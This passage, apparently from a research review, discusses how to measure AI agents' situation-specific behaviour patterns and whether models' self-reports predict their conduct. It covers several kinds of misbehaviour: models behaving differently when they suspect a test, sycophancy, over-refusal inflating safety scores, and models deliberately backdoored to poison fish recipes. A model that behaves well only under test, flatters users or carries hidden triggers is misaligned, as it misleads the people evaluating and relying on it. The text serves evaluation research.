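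Still, agents can have habits that resemble response bias. An agent that refuses everything will look safe in any test where refusing is correct. For example, OpenAI's model trained for good conduct refused more requests than the comparison model, which explained part of its better scores. Requests that the agent should carry out are the equivalent of reverse-keyed items. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested refusals with 125 requests that a model should refuse and 375 that it should fulfill.

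### How labels can create a false signature

Suppose agents D and E choose between a risky action and a safe one, where one action is labeled 1 and the other 2. Neither agent has any preference about risk, but D picks the action labeled 2 in 80 percent of cases, and E picks the action labeled 1 in 80 percent. The test covers two kinds of situation, spending money and handling data, and within each kind its designer has always given the risky action the same label.

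| Situation | Label of the risky action | D takes the risk | E takes the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending money | 2 | 80% | 20% |
| Handling data | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Average | | 50% | 50% |

D seems bold with money and careful with data, and E seems the opposite. These profiles would recur every time the tester repeated the test, and they would predict behavior in held-out situations that used the same labels.

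The average scores are correct because the risky action has each label equally often over the whole test. Balancing the labels over the whole test is enough for a trait score, but a signature requires balance within each kind of situation. If the risky action had each label in half of the money situations and half of the data situations, both agents would take the risk 50 percent of the time in each kind.

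A balanced test can also measure a preference and a habit separately. Suppose an agent takes a risk with money 90 percent of the time when the risky action is option 2 and 50 percent when it is option 1. Without its habit of favoring the label "option 2", it would take the risk about 70 percent of the time, and the habit raises or lowers that rate by 20 points.

Question format needs balancing as well as labels. Gringras gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended answers scored 4.8 points better on a test of social bias and 19.6 points better on a test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. GPT-5.2 had the best sycophancy score in one format and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The scoring methods also differed, so the gap may not reflect a change in the models' behavior. A tester who used multiple choice for one kind of situation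 and free text for another could mistake such a gap for a signature.

For agents, a balanced test also includes situations in which the same disposition calls for opposite actions. To find out whether an agent is careful about deleting files, a tester could include some deletions that need approval and others that the user has already approved. A careful agent would ask only about the first group, while an agent that asks out of habit would ask about both.

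### The same actions through two interfaces

A balanced test can still measure the harness as much as the model. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) changed only how a harness presented an agent's possible actions. They compared the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which offers named tools with labeled fields, with a command-line interface (CLI), which accepts typed commands. They built both from one list of actions and sent the agent's choices through the same software, so the agent could do exactly the same things in either.

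Researchers tested six models on household tasks described in text, online shopping and science experiments. Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 on the household tasks with typed commands and 20.1 with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which moved it from joint third place to last. On shopping, it scored higher with MCP (64.4) than with typed commands (59.5).

That drop of 36.6 points was by far the largest of the 18 differences between the interfaces; the median difference was about 4 points. In 94.3 percent of 2,004 pairs of runs, the two versions of an agent diverged at some point in their actions, errors or results. Two runs through the same interface can also diverge by chance, so the score differences are better evidence of the interface's effect than this percentage.

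Most of these results concern success at a task, but Gringras found a similar pattern in tests closer to conduct. Six models answered questions directly and through three harnesses, producing 60,112 scored answers. The type of harness explained 0.5 percent of the variance, compared with 15.1 percent for the choice of test. Two harnesses changed the average safety score by less than a point. The third, which split each question into parts for separate calls to the model, lowered it by 7.3 points.

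The averages hid a large interaction between model and harness. On the sycophancy test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with the third harness, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. Format may again explain some of this, because the calls that handled the parts usually didn't receive the answer options. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on 128 workflows and also found that the models' safety rankings could change substantially between harnesses.

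Even a single setting can change the profile. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of a 9-billion-parameter model on medical advice, some of it harmful, then tested whether they declined resources and powers that their tasks didn't require. When the model reasoned before answering, a copy trained on 75 percent harmful advice was indistinguishable from one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the copy trained on harmful advice declined 30 percentage points less often than the other. It also gave harmful answers to 42 percent of new medical questions, compared with 2 percent when it reasoned.

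A profile measured in one harness describes the whole agent, including its settings. Anyone who wants to attribute the profile to the model has to show that it recurs in other harnesses.

### When a situation looks like a test

Some situations also look more like tests than others. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of an agent's situation and examined how often three Claude 4.5 models wrote that they might be in a test. A conflict between the agent's goal and the company's raised the odds of such a remark, as one might expect, since staged conflicts are common in safety tests. Goal conflict and the other strategic factors, including oversight and threats, each changed the odds by at most a factor of two.

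An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can itself be an "if" in its signature, and it tends to occur together with the features that testers want to study. An agent that seems to behave well under threat may do so only because the threat makes it suspect a test.

If a goal conflict only doubles the odds that an agent suspects a test, suspicion can explain only a limited part of the conflict's measured effect. Suppose the agent misbehaves in 30 percent of runs when it suspects nothing and in 10 percent when it suspects a test, and the conflict raises suspicion from 20 to 33 percent of runs. If the conflict has no other effect, misbehavior falls only from 26 to about 23 percent. Suspicion could therefore hide a small part of a conflict's effect, but it is unlikely to produce a large effect by itself.

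This calculation assumes that a model's suspicion of a test shows up in its responses, and it may not. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction in the internal activity of six open models that separates test questions from real conversations. At each model's best layer, the direction correctly ranked a random test question against a random conversation more than 70 percent of the time. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses contained no sign of suspicion, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses did. The signal may also partly reflect differences in style and subject between test questions and ordinary conversations.

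The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes behavior is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behavior. With the note, almost all the models mentioned testing more often, and their own values biased their answers much less. But the note is a far stronger cue than a suspicion of being tested, and a model may take it as a request to be careful. Kaplan cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. In Kaplan's own experiment, harmful training changed answers to the most test-like questions at least as much as answers to the others.

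Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

For every kind of situation, a tester can add or remove cues that suggest a test, or have people rate how artificial each scenario looks and include the ratings in the analysis. Neither method can rule out an agent that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test and badly otherwise. Such an agent would have a very stable if-then signature, but a tester would see only how it behaves when it recognizes a test.

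### Behavior that almost never happens

The behavior that matters most is often too rare to measure a profile from. In the experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues, many models never misbehaved in some environments, and the researchers left 6 of the 23 models out of one comparison because the data were inconclusive.

If an agent never misbehaves in 20 runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For larger numbers of runs, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so it takes 300 clean runs to lower it to 1 percent. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 0.5 percent of runs in one kind of situation and in 5 percent in another. A tester who ran each situation 20 times would have about a one in three chance of seeing no violations in either, and so missing the tenfold difference.

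A profile needs about p(1 − p)/d² runs in one kind of situation to beat an average there, where p is the agent's true rate and d is the difference between that rate and the one the averages predict. If the true rate is 1 percent and the averages predict 1.5 percent, that is about 400 runs in that kind of situation alone. A row of zeros is still useful because it puts an upper bound on how often the agent is likely to misbehave in the situations tested, but it doesn't show that the agent would respond to all of them alike if the pressure increased.

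Järviniemi and colleagues suggest studying milder or more ambiguous behavior, which occurs more often. For example, a tester could record how often an agent stretches its instructions a little, instead of waiting for it to deceive someone. This gives a measurable profile, but whoever uses it must still show that serious misconduct follows the same pattern.

### Minimum checks for a claimed signature

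A signature should pass at least these checks before anyone relies on it:

1. **Repeat the measurement on the same agent.** The two profiles should resemble each other more than they resemble other agents' profiles. Kaplan compared two samples from each of 40 model configurations and found that they typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest, although nothing had changed. A difference of that size between situations may be noise.
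2. **Balance labels, positions, answer formats and correct actions within each kind of situation.** Balance over the whole test is not enough.
3. **Use several different scenarios of each kind, and treat the scenario as the unit of evidence.** Kaplan wrote 30 questions on self-interest and had a model phrase each in six ways, but based the margins of error on 30 questions, not 180.
4. **Try more than one harness and reasoning setting.** Otherwise, attribute the signature only to the agent as tested.
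5. **Vary or rate how much each scenario looks like a test.** The pattern should remain when scenarios that look equally artificial are compared.
6. **State what the test could have missed.** A report of "no difference" should say how large a difference the data still allow, and a rate of zero should come with the number of runs and an upper limit.
7. **Predict behavior in held-out situations better than the averages do.** The new situations should vary the labels and formats too.

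## Whether questions about specific situations predict behavior better than trait questionnaires

Testing an agent in many kinds of situation takes far more work than asking it how it would behave. If an agent's character consists of if-then patterns, specific questions should get more useful answers than general ones. Office agent A asks a person before 70 percent of large deletions but only 10 percent of small purchases. It could accurately answer "usually" to "Would you ask before deleting a large folder?", but "Are you careful?" has no single right answer because A's behavior varies with the situation.

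### Why narrow questions should do better

Psychologists reached a similar idea when they tried to explain why attitudes predicted behavior so badly. In 1937 Corey found a correlation of only .02 between scores on an established attitude scale and behavior. Armitage and Christian recount that Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen noticed researchers often used general attitudes, such as attitudes to religion, to predict specific acts, such as going to church. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) defined attitudes and behavior by four elements: action, target, context and time. In earlier studies, they found strong links only where attitude and behavior matched in at least action and target.

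Broad questions can also predict behavior, if the behavior is measured just as broadly. *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure* describes a field experiment in which 44 residents of a town could take part in various environmental activities over eight months. Their environmental attitudes correlated .29 on average with single activities, and more strongly with an index that combined them. Epstein would have expected this, since the index averages out whatever is peculiar to each activity.

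Dividing the variance in behavior into person, situation and interaction shows how much better a question about a specific situation could predict behavior than a trait questionnaire. Within one situation, people differ because of their averages, their own responses to that situation (the interaction), and chance. A perfect trait score captures only the averages, while a perfect answer about the situation also captures the interaction, so the two would predict equally well if there were no interaction. In Lakey's figures for Dutch and Italian students, person, situation and interaction each account for 12 percent of the variance in the Big Five. Within a single situation, the 12 percent due to situation drops out, leaving 88 percent. If everything besides person and interaction is noise, the highest possible correlation with behavior is √(12/88), or .37, for a trait score and √(24/88), or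 .52, for a specific answer.

Studies that measure prediction find that people's intentions to do a specific thing predict their behavior better than broad traits do. Many of these studies use Ajzen's *Theory of Planned Behavior*, which traces a behavior to the person's intention to do it. The intention depends on their attitude to the behavior, the social pressure they feel, and how much control they think they have. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a correlation of about .47 between people's intentions and the matching behavior, while correlations for broad traits rarely exceed about .20.

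The .47 comes from *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001), which pooled 185 studies. In some of these, participants reported their own behavior as well as their intentions, which makes the theory look more accurate. It explained 31 percent of the variance in self-reported behavior and 21 percent when researchers used observations or other objective measures. A better prediction from a specific question also doesn't prove that people have signatures, since someone may intend to go to church on Sunday only because they promised a neighbor a lift.

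### Big Five scores and what models do

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared broad self-reports with behavior in 12 models. The models answered a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-control, then did four tasks adapted from psychology:

- *Risk-taking:* the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would bring rewards and others penalties.
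- *Implicit bias:* it matched names from two social groups with contrasting words, such as "good" and "bad".
- *Honesty:* it answered factual questions, half of them altered to include invented names, and rated its confidence once when answering and again on review.
- *Sycophancy:* it answered a moral dilemma, then faced the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion.

Honesty had two scores, one for how well confidence matched accuracy and one for how well the two confidence ratings agreed. Only about 24 percent of the links between a self-reported trait and a behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent went in the direction that studies of people would suggest, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The larger models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 235B, at 82 percent, was reliably above chance.

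When the researchers also told the models to adopt an agreeable personality, the models described themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. Telling the models to adopt a personality with strong self-control changed what they reported about themselves but did not reliably change how many cards they turned over.

These results count less against traits than they seem to. The researchers compared runs of the same model under different prompts, random seeds and temperatures (a setting for how randomly a model picks its words). This tests whether a model is slightly more sycophantic in runs where it describes itself as slightly more agreeable. Trait theorists instead predict that a model that describes itself as more agreeable than other models will also behave more agreeably than they do.

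Zhao and colleagues made that comparison, using the factors they had found in records of agents at work. They matched four of the factors with Big Five traits, for example "energetic" with extraversion.

| Factor in behavior | Matching self-reported trait | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Energetic | Extraversion | .07 |
| Planful | Conscientiousness | .12 |
| Responsible | Agreeableness | −.20 |

The fourth match, between "deliberate" and conscientiousness, was no stronger in the expected direction. The average correlation across all pairs of factors and traits was .11, ignoring signs. The reported significance levels imply that the researchers had questionnaire scores for about 65 models, and correlations between unrelated scores would average about .10 in a sample that size. The true correlation between "energetic" and extraversion could still be as high as .31, so a link as strong as Mischel's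 coefficient is unlikely but just possible.

The failure may come from a poor match between what the questionnaires ask about and the behavior measured, because an agent that writes "Great, I can see the file" is not necessarily extraverted. Response bias in the questionnaires could also have hidden a real link. The failure can't come from using a broad trait to predict a single act, since each factor score averages many runs.

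### Questions written for language models

The Big Five may describe the wrong qualities. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using 300 new questions about things models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers formed five reliable factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. For comparison, 151 people rated samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests.

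The self-reports correlated only .09 on average with these ratings. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at .40, but with 25 models even that could be chance. Guardedness is the most telling failure, because people agreed about it more than about any other factor, yet their ratings of it correlated −.14 with the self-reports. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

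The questionnaire also included short scenarios with four possible responses. The scenarios ranked the models differently from direct questions on the same subjects, with an average correlation of −.07. So a more concrete question can change the answer, but Contreras didn't test whether the scenario answers predicted behavior any better.

### Eleven models, four tasks and two questionnaires

Kocielnik and colleagues tested specific questions on 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the same four tasks as *The Personality Illusion*. Before a task, a model answered either a Big Five questionnaire or questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. A Big Five item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while a specific question was "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully."

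For each task, the specific questions covered two contrasting policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains in the card game, or judging independently and deferring when uncertain in the sycophancy task. The researchers ran each model under 27 combinations of temperature, seed and system prompt, which gave about 54 observations per model and task across the two policies. They scored behavior by how well it fit the policy in the questions, then correlated that score with the model's answers. They never told the models to be consistent.

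In half of the experiment, the questions and the task were in the same conversation, so the model could still see its answers when it acted. In the other half, the task began in a new conversation.

| Task | Correlation of answers with behavior, same conversation | Correlation of answers with behavior, separate conversations | How well behavior repeated between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
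| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The figures for honesty use the model's attitude to the policy, and the others use its intention.

Within one conversation, answers to questions about specific situations had an average correlation of .40 with behavior across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. Big Five scores did not predict behavior under the same conditions. The strongest trait correlation for each task was only .06 or .07, and 3 of 88 correlations were statistically significant, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

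The .40 is close to the human .47, but the human figure comes from comparing people with one another, while this one comes from comparing runs of a single model. The specific questions also had an advantage unrelated to self-knowledge. They described a policy, and reading about a policy may lead a model to follow it, whereas the Big Five statements did not describe one.

### When the answers are out of view

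The separate conversations remove that hint, and the link disappeared for sycophancy. The models gave fairly similar answers about sycophancy in both halves of the experiment (a correlation of .59), so it was mainly their behavior that changed. Models almost never gave in to the user after questions about judging independently, but several of the same models gave in 75 to 100 percent of the time in new conversations. An auditor who asks a model about sycophancy and tests it in the same conversation could therefore wrongly conclude that it rarely gives in to users.

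In Mischel's terms, the questions about independence created a strong situation. Part of the .40 therefore comes from the questions and answers remaining in view.

For honesty, most of the link between self-reports and behavior remained when the two were measured in separate conversations. For risk-taking, the link was already weak, and its fall from .22 to .12 could be due to chance. Models also differed greatly. Over all four tasks, the link fell from .75 to .65 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from .72 to −.14 for Qwen3 235B, but rose from .38 to .66 for Llama 3.3 70B. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a reliably positive link in separate conversations. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports steadier but did not restore the link in any of the other nine models.

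The negative correlations for implicit bias can arise even if a model's behavior never changes. Suppose a model always matches names and words in the same stereotyped way, and its intention score is high for sorting them without bias and low for going with its first impression. Its behavior fits the second policy better than the first, so intention and behavior correlate negatively. The .98 in the last column suggests that this is roughly what happened. This explanation is simpler than the one from Kocielnik and colleagues, who compare the correlations to people who try so hard to suppress a bias that they show more of it.

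The surviving link for honesty could arise similarly, if each model consistently prefers one policy and consistently acts in line with it. That would still be useful to know about a model, but the evidence would amount to about one comparison per model instead of 54, and it wouldn't show that the model can tell in which situations it would be dishonest.

### What repeated behavior says about stability

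Implicit bias seems very stable over time, since it repeated almost perfectly even though only one of the two conversations began with a questionnaire. Honesty repeated moderately well, at .45. Scoring by policy probably also affects these figures, because a steady lean toward one policy raises them. They are therefore better evidence that a model's general tendency persisted than that small differences in its behavior between settings did.

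The −.02 correlation for sycophancy doesn't show that sycophancy is unstable. One conversation started with questions about independent judgment and the other with the dilemma, and the models responded to that difference in situation. For three models, including Qwen3 235B, the correlation was about −.9, a large and orderly reversal. To measure temporal stability, the researchers would have had to run the separate conversation twice and compare the results. If the repeats agreed closely, the reversal would be an if-then pattern.

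### Models know about AI systems in general

A model's answers about itself may match its behavior in separate conversations without reflecting self-knowledge. A model that expects most AI systems to give in to an insistent user will often be right about itself, because it resembles them. Blandfort and Pawar checked for this in the nine tests they had used to measure how much behavior is specific to each model. They asked each model to predict how often it would show a behavior in each condition, and how often capable AI agents in general would. They then correlated both sets of predictions with the model's measured rates.

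| What the model was shown | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general | Average of other models' predictions about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | .04 | .16 | .10 |
| The exact test items | .24 | .28 | .35 |

More specific information helped, as Ajzen and Fishbein would expect. Asking about "you" made no detectable difference, since the gap between .24 and .28 is within the margin of error. The .35 overstates the other models' advantage, because averaging several predictions removes some of their random error. In a fairer comparison, which uses one model's predictions at a time, the predictions correlated .27 with that model's own behavior and .25 with the behavior of other models.

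Giving a model its own measured rates in other conditions raised the correlation only to .19. Given the same record, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted another model's behavior better (.28) than that model predicted its own. Newer and larger models were no better at predicting their own behavior from a description, although the uncertainty is too large to rule out a small improvement.

An agent's predictions about itself can be partly right and still miss what is distinctive about it. Suppose office agents A and B both know how often the average agent asks before acting, and each predicts that rate for itself.

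| | Large deletion | Large purchase | Small deletion | Small purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction by A and by B | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| A's actual rate | 70 | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| B's actual rate | 30 | 70 | 10 | 50 |

The prediction correlates .45 with both A's behavior and B's, because both agents ask more often when the stakes are large. An employer who read it would learn how situations affect agents in general, but not that A is riskier for purchases and B for deletions. Those differences are in the distinctive profiles, which the prediction omits.

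The results fit this account. Models predicted their own scores best on the knowledge test (.43), where nearly all models score low on the same subjects. The figure was .11 on the airline test, where models differed most in which rules they broke. The comparison is a little unfair because the models saw only the opening of each airline task and had to guess how a long exchange would develop.

After Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that the other models' behavior could predict, models' predictions from the exact items still correlated weakly (.12) with their own behavior. This remaining correlation might come from self-knowledge, or from the models' use of some feature of the items that affects some AI systems but not most of those in the comparison.

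Asking a model about itself did change the level of its predictions. On the six tests of harmful behavior, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the items. On the knowledge test, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Self-predictions are thus a poor guide to both an agent's average and its profile, and anyone who has to rely on a model's predictions would do better to ask it about AI agents in general.

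### What would overturn this

Specific questions predict behavior better than broad ones, but for now an agent's signature can be found only by watching what it does. To show otherwise, researchers would have to collect a model's predictions in one conversation and test its behavior in others. The predictions would have to match how the model's behavior differs from that of most models, in situations not used to develop the questions. They would also have to be more accurate than the model's predictions about AI agents in general and other models' predictions about themselves. Kocielnik and colleagues did not include these comparisons, so Claude Haiku 4.5's result of .65 is worth testing this way.

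Training might make such self-reports possible. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behavior, and the models became better at predicting the behaviors in those records. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their behavior before the training, and the improvement did not spread widely to other behaviors. A model with access to a current record of its behavior might describe itself accurately, but someone would first have to observe and record that behavior.

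*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) offers the most promising lead. The researchers worked with copies of one model, each trained to have a hidden behavior, most of which appeared only under a particular condition. One copy, for example, put a poisonous ingredient in recipes for fish but gave safe recipes for everything else. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on its training examples with its activity on ordinary prompts. They then trained a small add-on that kept the difference active while the model answered general questions about itself. With the add-on, the copies' reports identified all seven hidden behaviors, although some reports were still false.

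"If the recipe is for fish, add poison" is an if-then rule, so researchers can sometimes get a model to report such a rule. But these researchers had trained the rules into the model themselves, and their method needs the training examples that taught the behavior. Nobody has a short list of the examples that made one company's agent careful with files and another's careful with money. A stronger test would take two ordinary models whose signatures testers had already measured and check whether each model's reports matched its own signature better than the other's.
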